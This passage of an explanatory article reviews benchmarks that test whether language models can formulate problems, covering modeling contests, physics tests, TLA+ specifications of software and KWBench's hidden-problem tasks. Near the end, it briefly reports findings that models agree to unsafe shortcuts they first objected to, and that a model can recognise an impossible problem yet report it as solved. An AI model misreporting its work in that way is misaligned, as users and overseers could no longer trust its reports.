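The scores differ much more between contests. GPT-6 Astra averaged 82.9 on the CUMCM problems and 46.2 on the MCM problems, and GPT-5.5 averaged 79.7 and 39.8. Winning teams are more likely to disagree on the MCM problems, and when they do, even an excellent submission can't match all of them. So the gap doesn't by itself show that these systems are good at engineering problems and poor at open-ended ones.

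For the same reason, 64.58 percent doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra is about two-thirds as good as a winning team. A winning paper would also lose marks wherever it differed from the others. The benchmark has no scores for the winning papers, so there is no human result to compare with the table.

### When the winners disagree

One 2024 MCM problem asks about momentum in tennis, the idea that a player who is winning becomes more likely to keep winning. The paper that Wu and colleagues first used as their reference found no support for momentum, but ten of the 11 winning papers they collected found that it is real. A system that agreed with those ten would have lost marks under the single reference. When all 11 papers serve as the reference, a system scores 90.9 percent for agreeing with the ten and 9.1 percent for agreeing with the other paper.

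Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score reflects which valid statistical test a system chose rather than how well it modeled. The choice of test is a formulation decision, and a small difference can reverse the conclusion. Suppose there is no momentum, the server wins 65 percent of points, and each player serves half the time. The same player serves for a whole game, so a player who has just won a point is probably serving and is therefore more likely than not to win the next one. Within a game, players would win 54.5 percent of the points that follow a win (0.65² + 0.35²), but only 45.5 percent of those that follow a loss. A test would therefore show momentum if it ignored who was serving, but not if it accounted for the serve.

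Nothing published about the benchmark suggests that the ten papers made this mistake. But the example shows that most winning papers can agree on a wrong answer, particularly when many teams learned the same methods.

The problem also affects the ranking. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 36.4 on it, which is the average for one run that agreed with the majority and two that did not. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 9.1, so they apparently matched the lone paper in every run. Changing the answer in one of three runs moves a system's overall score by 1.5 points, about the gap between the two leaders. Wu and colleagues say they keep problems with such a split out of headline rankings, but the published averages include this one. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash falls from 4.8 points to 3.5.

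### When the reference is wrong

In a CUMCM problem from 2024, a festival dragon made of linked benches follows its head through a U-turn. Contestants must find how fast the head can move if no handle along the dragon may exceed 2 meters per second. Each handle's speed is a multiple of the head's speed, and the multiple changes during the turn. The head's maximum speed is 2 meters per second divided by the largest multiple any handle reaches.

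The winning paper used as the reference calculated the multiple once per second. The largest value it found was 1.422, which gave a head speed of 2/1.422, or 1.406 meters per second. But the true peak is 1.605, at 14.48 seconds, between two of the paper's calculations. The correct head speed is therefore 2/1.605, or 1.246 meters per second. At the paper's speed, one handle would reach 2.26 meters per second, which is over the limit of 2.

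Before Wu and colleagues found the error, 12 language models that gave the correct speed scored 49.82 percent, while two that matched the faulty paper scored 100. After the correction, the four systems with published results for each problem all score 83.4 rather than 100, presumably because at least one paper on the panel gives a different value.

The wrong answer would be hard to catch from the submitted numbers because they are consistent (1.406 times 1.422 is 2, as it should be). A checker has to recalculate the motion at finer intervals. The paper had the right quantities and constraint, but sampled the motion too coarsely when solving the problem. Success on this problem is therefore good evidence that a system can calculate carefully, but weaker evidence of how well it would formulate a problem whose structure was in doubt.

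### Units, scope and unseen assumptions

Wu and colleagues trace many of the low scores to differences in scale or scope, not to bad modeling. In the Juneau problem, the winning report gives a sustainability score of 1.007, while Claude Fable 5.1 gives 79.1 on a stated scale of 0 to 100. The template didn't specify a range, so both are acceptable. In a problem about lampreys, some papers report an index of host fish near 1,080, while AI systems report values between 0 and 1. When the researchers excluded two such indexes, every system's score rose by 0.05 to 2.62 points.

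Elsewhere, the reference divides a region into a 6-by-6 grid, while AI systems use hundreds of cells. Converting units can't fix this mismatch, because the fineness of the grid is part of the formal model, and a finer grid may well be better. Here the benchmark penalizes a legitimate alternative, which report grading avoids doing.

In a crop-planting problem, the winning paper's constraints contradict one another on the official data, so no plan can satisfy them all. Wu and colleagues replaced its result with the exact optimum of a workable version, a profit of 58.7 million yuan over seven years if farmers sell their surplus at half price. GPT-5.5 reported 66.5 million and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 70.4 million. No valid plan can beat an exact optimum within the same formal model, so these systems must have used different constraints or calculated profit differently. Profit alone isn't enough to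 tell whether they interpreted the problem better or left out a constraint. This matters more with one-sided scoring, because a system that drops a constraint will often report a "better" result, and only a feasibility check that covers the missing constraint would catch the omission.

The final numbers also don't show why a system chose its assumptions. The answer file is supposed to include modeling decisions and sensitivity tests, but these earn marks only if they are among the scored numbers. A system that justifies its visitor limit for Juneau gets the same marks for it as one that guesses the same limit. The template also supplies part of the formulation. It has entries for a daily limit and a visitor fee, so a system doesn't have to come up with these ways of managing tourism itself, as the students did.

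Detailed criteria like those of Liu, Huang and colleagues can give credit for a well-justified assumption, but a judge that only reads the report could easily accept 1.406 meters per second for the dragon. Numerical checks can catch an error like that, but they can't assess how well an assumption is justified. A tester could apply both to the same submissions, which would also show whether the reports with the best-defended assumptions tend to have the most accurate numbers.

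## Modeling physical situations and running software

When a formal model describes how something behaves, a tester can compare its predictions with what happens. For example, a queueing formula predicts how long patients at a clinic will wait, and a tester can time the actual waits. Observation can't settle whether the clinic should schedule the longest waiters first, because that depends on the clinic's goals. Where predictions can be checked this way, tests based on physical situations or running software don't always need a single reference formulation, because very different submissions can all pass if they predict correctly.

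### How an idealization decides the equation

An idealization is a deliberate simplification, such as treating a surface as frictionless. If gravity is the only force on a ball dropped from a height h of 20 meters, the ball lands at a speed of √(2gh), where g is 9.81 m/s². This gives 19.8 meters per second for any ball.

Air resistance grows roughly with the square of the speed v. Including it changes the equation of motion to

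m · dv/dt = mg − ½ρCAv²

where m is the ball's mass, ρ the density of air, A the ball's cross-section and C a number that depends on its shape. The ball stops accelerating when the two terms on the right are equal, at a terminal speed u = √(2mg/(ρCA)). It lands at

v = u · √(1 − e^(−2gh/u²))

The table compares a steel ball with a table-tennis ball. Both are 4 centimeters across, but they weigh 263 and 2.7 grams. With C = 0.47 and ρ = 1.2 kg/m³, their terminal speeds are 85 and 8.6 meters per second.

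| | Landing speed (m/s) | Time to fall (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Either ball, ignoring air | 19.8 | 2.02 |
| Steel ball, with air | 19.5 | 2.03 |
| Table-tennis ball, with air | 8.6 | 2.92 |

Ignoring the air changes the predicted speed of the steel ball by about 1 percent, but it more than doubles that of the table-tennis ball. The error also depends on the height of the drop. Over 1 meter, the table-tennis ball lands at 4.2 meters per second and the simple equation predicts 4.4, which is close enough for many purposes.

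A modeler can notice the problem by calculation, without dropping the balls. The ratio of air resistance to weight is v²/u², where u is the ball's terminal speed. At 19.8 meters per second, the ratio is 5 percent for the steel ball but more than 500 percent for the table-tennis ball, so the table-tennis ball could never reach that speed by falling.

### Why most physics tests supply the idealizations

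If a question includes the words "ignore air resistance", the solver no longer has to decide whether air resistance matters and only has to do the algebra. Most physics tests remove such decisions because they grade a single final answer. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo et al., 2025) contains 500 problems, from high-school to Physics Olympiad level. Each answer is one symbolic expression, which a program compares with the reference. This is fair only if all correct solutions give equivalent expressions, so the rules require problem statements that have one interpretation and need no unstated assumptions. Reviewers also used language models' answers to find and remove ambiguous wording.

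*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one of the problems. Three identical balls lie touching on a smooth floor, with a rope around them at the height of their centers. A fourth ball of the same weight P rests on top, and the solver must find the tension in the rope. The reference answer is √6P/18. Words such as "identical" and "smooth" supply most of the idealizations, but the answer also assumes that the rope had no tension before the fourth ball was added. If the lower balls still press against each other with a force N, the tension is √6P/18 + N. A solver who noticed this would still have to assume that N is zero to be marked correct.

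Qiu and colleagues also located the first mistake in solutions by seven older language models to 50 of the problems. Only about 1 to 12 percent of these mistakes were in manipulating equations already on the page. Nearly all the others were formulation errors, in which the model misread the situation or wrote an equation that the situation didn't justify. Qiu and colleagues attributed only 4 to 21 percent of the mistakes to misperceiving the physical situation and the rest to reasoning, but their "reasoning" category includes applying a law that doesn't hold, such as conservation of angular momentum when an outside torque acts.

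PHYBench's original scores are out of date. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 37 percent, compared with 62 percent for physics students. In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published an audit in which physicists checked PHYBench and five other physics tests. On 100 PHYBench problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.5 percent with the original grader, which gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18. With a new grader and 13 flawed problems removed, it scored 90 percent. Its corrected scores on the six tests ranged from 79 to 95 percent.

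In the audit, a missing assumption counts as a flaw in the test if the answer depends on it and the problem's wording doesn't settle it. The physicists removed such problems or added the assumption. This makes the grading fairer, but it means the high scores measure how well language models solve physics problems after someone else has chosen the idealizations.

A tester could leave the choice of physical model open by naming a real object and the accuracy required. For example, the tester could ask how long a table-tennis ball takes to fall 20 meters, to within 10 percent. The language model would have to estimate the ball's size and mass and decide whether the air matters, and the tester could check the answer by dropping a ball. Many engineering and estimation questions have this form, as does the larger contest problem on smartphone battery drain. *PhysMent* (2026) places a language model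 in a physics simulator with 26 tools and leaves it to decide which quantities to measure and which forces to apply. The simulator then verifies the answer, although it contains idealizations of its own.

### Grading the setup before the solution

Another approach is to have the language model write down its setup before it solves the problem. In *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (October 2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues built a training method based on this approach to reduce what they call modeling drift, in which a language model changes a problem without saying so and then reasons consistently about the changed version.

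In one example, a ball slides along a horizontal rail from A to B, then follows an arc of radius R into an electric field. A language model writes that B is higher than A by R, although the rail is horizontal. It then calculates that the square of the ball's speed is negative, which is impossible. It removes the contradiction by setting the electric field to zero instead of rechecking the heights.

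The method requires a modeling block with five fields:

- objects, with their properties and the forces on them
- constraints, both stated and implied
- representation, which is a coordinate system, a timeline, a graph of interactions, a table of states or none of these
- mapping, which turns the constraints into equations
- plan, which outlines how to answer each part of the question.

To score the block, GPT-4o-mini extracts three kinds of statement from it: which law governs a quantity, which quantity links two equations, and which assumption an equation depends on. It does the same for a reference based on the worked solution. For each kind, the score is

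F1 = 2 × (matching statements) / (submitted statements + reference statements)

If the submission has five statements, the reference has four, and three match, F1 is 6/9, or 0.67. The block's score is the average of the three F1 values. If the only fault is a missing assumption, only the third value falls, so the separate values help show what went wrong.

This score still comes from comparison with a reference, but a second score tests how the solution behaves when run. The language model writes its solution as pseudocode, and another model translates it into a Python program. A checker then runs tests based on 147 templates of physical laws, such as whether energy balances and whether the result responds correctly to changed inputs. In the rail problem, the ball's speed at the end of the arc is √(3gR), so a 10 percent larger radius should raise the speed by about 5 percent, and a program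 that only printed a memorized number would fail.

The checker can also reject correct solutions. In a problem about a gas cycle, a solution whose answers were all correct failed four of nine tests because it counted work done on the gas as positive, whereas the checker counted work done by the gas as positive.

The table shows how Qwen3-VL-8B, a small language model, did on 120 test problems after different kinds of training.

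| What the training rewarded | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0 |
| Final answers | 32.8 |
| An LLM judge's rating of the whole response | 37.1 |
| Final answers and the modeling block | 44.0 |
| Final answers and the solving tests | 45.3 |
| All three | 47.9 |

Rewarding the modeling block helped, but rewarding the solving tests helped about as much, so better formulation can't explain all of the improvement. The last three versions were also first trained on solutions rewritten to include a modeling block. Without that initial training, the full method scored 37.3 percent.

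These results contrast with those of Cao and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell when they trained one language model to write formulations for another to solve. In Yang, Liu and colleagues' work, the same model writes the setup and uses it. They trained only small models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much the method would help a leading system.

They also tried replacing the F1 score with an LLM judge that rated the modeling block from 1 to 5. The trained model then scored 47.1 percent instead of 47.9, a smaller difference than between repeated runs of the same training. With a weaker language model as the grader, the results were 44.2 percent for the judge and 45.8 for F1. When a smaller model was trained, they were 40.2 and 43.0. F1, which relies on extracting and matching statements, thus seems to suffer less than an overall rating when the grader is weak.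 However, the experiment compares the models trained with each score, and doesn't show which score a physicist would agree with.

### Discovering the laws of a simulated world

All of these tasks use familiar physical laws. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) contains 22 simulated worlds with altered laws, so that recalling a textbook isn't enough. In some, a force fades unusually quickly with distance or reverses over time. Others contain invisible particles.

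A language model has up to 16 rounds to investigate a world. In each round it can release particles, setting their positions, speeds and sometimes other properties, and choose when to measure them. The simulator returns their paths with some noise. At the end, the language model submits a written explanation and a Python program that predicts motion.

The prediction error is the average squared distance between predicted and true positions for new particles, divided by the variance of the true paths. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.6, grades the explanation from 0 to 1 using a rubric that people wrote for each world. A run passes if its prediction error is below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 0.9. Wiemann and colleagues ran 11 language models five times in each world. The table lists the seven that passed at least once.

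| Language model | Explanation | Prediction error | Runs passed (%) | Worlds passed at least once (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.24 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

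GPT-5.5 predicted best and Opus 4.7 explained best, though their explanation scores are too close to separate. The gap between prediction and explanation is clearer among GPT-5.5's runs, at least 11 of which must have predicted the motion well without an explanation good enough to pass. About 24 of its 110 runs passed, while 35 of its 55 runs on the 11 worlds that Wiemann and colleagues have made public met the prediction threshold.

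Opus 4.7's explanations kept improving with more rounds of experiments, while GPT-5.5's stopped improving after four rounds, although its prediction error continued to fall. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it.

The choice of experiment can determine which law looks right. In one world, a force alternates between attraction and repulsion every two units of time. In a successful run, Opus 4.7 saw a hint of oscillation, measured for longer and found the pattern. In a failed run, it guessed that the force was constant and then measured over shorter and shorter times. The force changes by less than 5 percent in the first 0.2 units, so these measurements could only confirm the wrong guess.

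A wrong law can also be accurate over a limited range of distances. In a world where the force decays exponentially with distance r, DeepSeek-R1 proposed a force proportional to 1/r^1.5. With the fitted constant, the proposed force is within 20 percent of the true force at distances between 1 and 2, but about 15 times too strong at a distance of 10.

The reverse also happened in a world with an ordinary inverse-square force, where four of GPT-5.5's five runs found the correct law but failed on predictions. One test sent a particle straight through the center, where the formula becomes infinite, and the programs handled this badly. Judged by prediction error alone, these runs would look like failures to find the law.

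Some low explanation scores may be unfair. One world uses a fractional Laplacian, a generalization of the equation that normally relates a gravitational field to its source. Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force and predicted the motion almost perfectly, but the judge gave it half marks for missing the fractional equation. In two dimensions, a fractional Laplacian of order one-half produces an inverse-square force with a strength of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. Qwen3.5 had estimated 0.16, so it probably had the right force but didn't name the equation behind it.

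The hardest worlds required the language models to propose things they couldn't see. One contained ten hidden sources of gravity, and neither Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 ever suggested them. In one run, Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could cause and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. This is a basic failure of formulation, because adjusting the constants can't make up for a missing object.

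*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) also uses altered physics, including a world where force equals mass times velocity. It scores induction, formulation, prediction and review separately, so a tester can see which step failed. In its hardest world, the models had particular trouble with quantitative calculation.

### Describing real software

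With software, the tester has access to both the system itself and its behavior. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) ask language models to write formal models of 11 real systems from their source code. The benchmark, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, covers concurrent systems, which run several activities at once, and distributed systems, which run on several computers.

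The simplest system is a spinlock, which lets one thread of a program at a time use a shared resource while the others keep trying. A formal model of it needs variables for whether the lock is taken and what each thread is doing, and rules for how these can change. The language models write this in TLA+, a specification language that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft use. A program called a model checker can then search the reachable states for one in which two threads hold the lock.

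The instructions list what to include and leave out. For the spinlock, they require locking, unlocking and spinning, and exclude debugging output. The testers have therefore already decided part of the abstraction, but the language model still has to choose the variables and divide the behavior into steps.

Four automatic checks follow:

1. Syntax: is the text valid TLA+?
2. Execution: how many of the formal model's actions run without an error?
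3. Conformance: do logs recorded from the real software correspond to possible paths through the formal model?
4. Required properties: does the formal model satisfy conditions that the system should meet, such as never letting two threads hold the lock?

A formal model must pass the syntax check to reach the second check, and must be executable to reach the last two checks. People don't have to write a reference formal model, which can take experts months or years for a complex system. Adding a new system to the benchmark took about four days, mostly to make the software record suitable logs. People still have to write the required properties. Another language model matches the names in the submission to those in the logs.

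The table gives results for the spinlock and for Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. Each row shows the best of five attempts. In the last row, the language model first translates the code statement by statement.

| System and language model | Syntax (%) | Execution (%) | Conformance (%) | Properties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinlock, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
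| Spinlock, GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| Raft, GPT-5 | 48 | | | |
| Raft, Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 25 | 8 | 69 |
| Raft, Claude Sonnet 4 with translation | 100 | 67 | 15 | 92 |

These language models date from 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer syntax errors. The weak conformance scores are more relevant to formulation. The Raft code has more than 2,000 lines, including many low-level details that don't affect how the servers reach agreement. Cheng, Tang and colleagues found that these details distracted the language models. Sometimes the language models imitated well-known TLA+ examples and missed what was specific to the system they were modeling.

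For nine systems, experts also compared the submissions with formal models written by people. Some submissions lacked important variables or actions, while others included unnecessary detail or fixed a value that should have been adjustable. Several combined a long series of changes into one action.

Combining steps in a formal model can hide the error the model is supposed to reveal. Suppose a thread acquires a lock by checking whether it is free and then marking it as taken in a separate step. Two threads could both check before either marks it, and both would enter the critical section. If the formal model treats checking and marking as one indivisible step, this can't happen, so the model checker wrongly reports that the lock is safe. The real spinlock uses an indivisible operation, so the combined step is correct there.

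Other errors involve assumptions that aren't in the source code. The formal models violated 8 percent of the required safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, but 42 percent of the liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. For example, a thread that takes the lock should eventually release it, but it can do so only if the processor eventually lets it continue. Without this fairness assumption, the model checker can find a run in which the thread stops forever while holding the lock.

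Imperfect formal models can still be useful. Language models wrote formal models of earlier versions of five systems without hints about bugs, and a model checker found a known bug in each system. In the Asterinas operating system, for example, a failed attempt to take a lock could unlock it for everyone.

### What each check can prove

The Raft results also show why a tester needs both of the last two checks. Claude Sonnet 4's best formal model satisfied 92 percent of the required properties but matched the logs for only 15 percent of the actions. The property check establishes that the formal model behaves as the system should, but a formal model can do that and still barely resemble the software.

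As an extreme example, a formal model of the spinlock in which no thread ever takes the lock would satisfy all five of the example properties that Cheng, Tang and colleagues publish. Two threads never hold the lock at once, no thread fails to release it, and all threads are eventually idle because they are always idle. The model would fail the conformance check, since the logs show threads taking the lock.

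A formal model in which anything can happen at any time would pass the conformance check, because every log would match a possible path. It would fail the property check, which would find two threads holding the lock. Together, the checks rule out models that allow everything or almost nothing. They still cover only the recorded runs and the states that the model checker explored, which in the published spinlock example involve three threads.

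A correct physical prediction also doesn't always show that the formal model behind it is right. Suppose a tester measures the speed of table-tennis balls after very long falls. One model makes air resistance proportional to the square of the speed, and another makes it proportional to the speed itself. Each has a constant that the modeler can fit to the data, so both predict 8.6 meters per second. More drops of the same ball from great heights won't show which model is right.

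If the tester fills the ball until it weighs four times as much, the first formal model predicts a terminal speed of 17 meters per second and the second predicts 35, so one measurement can show which is wrong. But the tester needs some idea of which other laws might fit the data to find such a measurement.

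## Tests that do not say what kind of problem it is

Most of the tests described so far give away part of the answer by specifying the kind of formal model to write, such as an optimization program, an equation of motion or a TLA+ specification. The clinic's long waits might call for a queue, a timetable or a statistical comparison, or for a game if physicians overbook because the hospital pays them for each patient. The instruction "write an optimization model" leaves only the timetable and prompts the language model to look for decision variables, an objective and constraints.

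A test of whether a language model can recognize the type of problem has to leave out other clues as well as the type's name. A list of subtasks can reveal the type, as can an answer form with a blank for each decision, or a note that one of the figures is surprising. The request also needs a plausible wrong reading, because otherwise a model could succeed just by doing what it was asked. *XYBench* (Wiggers, 2026) describes more than 8,000 questions of this kind from the research institute Ai2. In one, a user whose frosting won't stay on the cupcakes asks how to make it thicker, but the frosting is sliding off because the cupcakes haven't cooled.

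### How KWBench hides the problem

KWBench (Maloo, April 2026) applies this idea to professional work. Of its 223 tasks, 185 come from real incidents and 38 are adapted from other benchmarks. They draw on six patterns from game theory, the study of situations in which each party's outcome depends on what the others do.

| Pattern | Something a professional should notice |
|---|---|
| Signaling | A job candidate can claim to have a better offer at no cost to herself |
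| Principal and agent | A lawyer who recommends an $80,000 audit is never blamed for being too cautious |
| Mechanism design | Sales staff gain by filling in a form badly |
| Coalitions | Two board members from the same investment firm will vote together |
| Interdependence | A team that is already relegated can still decide which rival goes down with it |
| Omission | A large sale is reported as closed, but nobody from purchasing, legal or security has taken part |

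The language model gets an ordinary request, such as preparing an assessment for a committee, usually with a file of memos, figures or contract excerpts. The recommended system prompt is "You are completing a task. Be thorough and specific." The model has a code interpreter for every task, so failures are unlikely to come from arithmetic errors.

Maloo also controlled how conspicuous the clues were. Early versions of some files revealed the answer, such as one that described contract terms as "Surprisingly loose" and another that calculated the multiple the buyer was paying. Maloo replaced such comments with raw data and rewrote facts that stood out because of their wording or position. The files still contain every fact needed to see the problem. But they average only 50 to 100 lines, so someone has already selected these facts from the months of emails and meetings that a real manager would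 have to remember.

An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, then checks 15 yes-or-no criteria for each response. Five are mandatory, five are "good-to-have" and five are "ideal". If the response fails any mandatory criterion, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i

where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets. A response that meets all five mandatory criteria, three good-to-have ones and two ideal ones scores 0.71. If it misses one mandatory criterion, it scores 0, however good the rest is. Maloo's reason for this gate is that a polished analysis of the wrong problem is worse than useless, because the client may act on it.

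### An offer that expires in 48 hours

In one scenario, a buyer offers to acquire a company. The owners have 48 hours to reply, and the buyer wants them to negotiate with no one else for 60 days. According to Maloo, language models respond with a discounted cash flow valuation, which adds up the cash a company is expected to generate, giving less weight to later years.

Suppose the company will produce $10 million next year, this amount will grow by 3 percent a year, and the owners discount future money at 13 percent a year. The company is then worth 10/(0.13 − 0.03), or $100 million. If the buyer offers $120 million, the owners should accept it based on this valuation.

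The expert reasons that a rational buyer doesn't overpay, so an offer of $120 million suggests the company is worth at least that much to this buyer, and perhaps far more. The deadline keeps the owners from finding out how much more, and exclusivity takes away their leverage. This is a signaling problem, in which one party knows something the other doesn't and its visible actions reveal part of it.

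To see what difference this makes, suppose the owners think the company's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $120 million to $200 million. They can ask for a higher price p, and if the buyer refuses, they keep a company worth $100 million. On average, in millions, they end up with

100 + (p − 100)(200 − p)/80

The best price to ask is $150 million. The buyer accepts it 62.5 percent of the time, and the owners average about $131 million, compared with $120 million if they accept the first offer. The cash flow valuation can't produce this advice, because it has no variable for what the buyer knows. The expert still needs it to calculate the $100 million that the owners' company is worth to them if the buyer refuses.

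Recognizing the signaling problem doesn't settle what the owners should do. If the company is worth at most $140 million to the buyer, asking for more than $120 million lowers the owners' average result, so they should accept. And the deadline is evidence of a bargain only if buyers who expect a bargain set short deadlines more often than others do, since a buyer whose bank loan expires on Friday might set the same one.

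### What the pass rates measure

Maloo ran 16 language models from ten developers three times each and reported each model's best run. Claude Opus 4.6 passed the gate on 27.9 percent of tasks, GPT-5.4 on 21.1 percent and GLM-5 Turbo on 20.4 percent. On 107 of the tasks, no model passed. Newer versions have since replaced the leading models, so these scores describe the systems of early 2026.

The gate makes ability look lower than a criterion-by-criterion score would. A language model that met each mandatory criterion 77 percent of the time, independently of the others, would pass all five only about 27 percent of the time. The headline score also covers more than recognition. The paper classifies only 85 tasks as mainly testing whether the language model recognizes the game, while 105 test "domain execution", such as financial analysis or research planning, and 33 test judgment under pressure.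 Pass rates ranged from 0 to 39 percent in the recognition categories and from 50 to 75 percent in the execution categories. These rates appear to count a task as passed if any of the top eight language models passed it, since a single system's rates would have to be much lower. The contrast supports Maloo's view that recognition is the harder part, although the two groups of tasks also differ in subject and in how demanding their criteria are.

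Responses that scored zero still met about half of the other criteria. Opus 4.6 met around 60 percent of the good-to-have criteria on the tasks it failed. On the tasks it passed, it averaged 82.6 percent. Passing automatically earns 40 of those points, which implies that it met about 71 percent of the good-to-have and ideal criteria on those tasks. So its failed responses were nearly as thorough as its successful ones, and a client would have trouble telling them apart by their polish.

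The leading systems often passed different tasks. Opus 4.6 passed 61 and GPT-5.4 passed 47, but they shared only 26, or 32 percent of the 82 tasks that at least one of them passed. They would share about 13 if their successes were unrelated, and 47 if Opus 4.6 had passed every task that GPT-5.4 passed. Maloo concludes that each system recognizes different things.

Chance could explain part of the difference, because the same language model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Total scores typically varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points between runs, but a model can get the same total by passing different tasks. Comparing two runs of Opus 4.6 task by task would show how much of the difference is due to chance. The same uncertainty affects Maloo's suggestion of sending tasks to different systems. Between them, the top eight systems passed 113 different tasks, nearly twice as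 many as Opus 4.6 alone, but a client would have to know in advance which system would succeed on a given task.

### Stating a concept and applying it

The paper offers little evidence for Maloo's claim that language models can explain a concept on request and still not apply it unprompted. It reports no scores for questions about the concepts themselves, and it leaves the decisive experiment, running the same tasks with explicit hints, to future work. KWBench shows that language models often fail these tasks, but not how often they fail despite knowing the concept.

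A tester could find out whether language models fail to recognize the problem or fail to analyze it by giving each scenario in three versions. One would be neutral, one would warn generally that other parties may have hidden motives, and one would name the kind of problem. If telling the models that they faced a signaling problem raised the pass rate from 28 to 80 percent, their main difficulty would be recognizing it. If the rate rose only to 35 percent, they would mostly be unable to carry out the analysis.

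Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, made this kind of comparison using science questions that contain a fatal flaw. One question gives a classifier's results on balanced data as 95 percent accuracy, 90 percent precision and 85 percent recall, and asks for its F1 score. Those figures can't all be true. With 100 positive and 100 negative cases, that precision and recall would mean 15 missed positives and about nine false positives, so accuracy would be about 88 percent. GPT-4 calculated the F1 score without mentioning the contradiction, but identified it when asked whether the question had a problem.

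The table shows how often four language models identified the flaw in 1,000 such questions.

| Language model | Question alone (%) | Told to mention any problem (%) | Asked if there is a problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

The gap is large, but the last column probably overstates how well these language models could detect flawed questions. Every question in the test set is flawed, so a language model that called every question flawed would score well when asked directly. Including sound questions would reveal such false alarms. The language models tested are also old.

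Newer language models seem to depend less on being told what to look for. *EnigmaForge* (2026) gives models the same tasks with the question either stated or left for them to find in a story. It reports that withholding the question lowered most leading systems' scores by 9 to 20 percentage points. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash lost 37 points and Grok-4.6 lost none. Most systems still uncovered most of the hidden facts without the question. They more often failed to turn those facts into the right decision.

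In teamwork, too, language models often fail to act on a problem they have recognized. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) examines 5,094 failed runs by 18 language models. In 45 percent of these runs, and 62 percent of those by the most advanced systems, the model had noticed the problem before it failed. For example, a model might object to an unsafe shortcut and later agree to it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) finds that a model can notice that a problem is impossible and still report it as solved.

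KWBench's gate can't distinguish these failures from failures of recognition. One task asks for the goals of a performance improvement plan for an engineer who has driven colleagues away, has sued a former employer and is the only person who understands three critical systems. The expert expects another lawsuit, so the mandatory criteria require goals that are objective and don't depend on colleagues' cooperation. All 16 language models scored zero. Maloo reports that the models treated the earlier lawsuit as background, which suggests a recognition failure. But a response that warned about a lawsuit and also told the engineer to take part in code reviews would also score zero.

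A language model may also be able to define a concept but not use it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older language models on 32 concepts from game theory, literature and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, they still failed about 40 percent of the tasks that asked them to produce or edit an example. The questions named the concept, so the models didn't fail because they couldn't recognize which concept applied, and a hint naming it again wouldn't have helped. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found no significant average gain from hints about which patterns to consider in an abstract reasoning test, and attributes the difficulty to the reasoning itself.

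### Whose reading is correct?

KWBench treats one expert reading of each situation as correct. Maloo defends this by arguing that the mandatory criteria mostly describe mistakes to avoid, and that people can agree that something is a mistake without agreeing on the ideal answer. Practitioners also reviewed the scenarios and the reasoning behind them.

This defense works well for some tasks. In one, which only Opus 4.6 passed, a language model must decide which matches on the final day of the 2020–21 season of Spain's football league have to be played at the same time. Eibar will be relegated whatever happens, but its match can still affect which other club is saved. If Eibar wins, it finishes level on points with two rivals, and the rule for three-way ties saves a different rival from the one that the two-way rule would save. Anyone can check this from the standings and the rules.

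Other criteria prescribe a decision. In another task, a company with six months of money left is deciding between a 40 percent pay cut for everyone and layoffs that save the same amount. The response must choose layoffs, on the grounds that a pay cut would drive away the employees with the best alternatives. The argument is serious, but layoffs can also make good employees leave. A response that weighed both risks and preferred the pay cut would score zero. Across the benchmark, 28 percent of mandatory criteria explicitly test whether the response avoids a trap, so a defense based on traps doesn't obviously cover the rest.

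Maloo acknowledges that KWBench has no human baseline, so it is hard to know how low a score of 27.9 percent is. Experts with an independent 80 percent chance of satisfying each mandatory criterion would pass only 33 percent of the tasks.

Maloo, the paper's only author, works for a company called Clio AI and made the final choice of criteria. The paper doesn't discuss this as a possible conflict of interest. However, Clio AI has no system in the ranking. Maloo has also released the tasks, expert notes and scoring software, so researchers who disagree with the criteria can write new ones from the notes.

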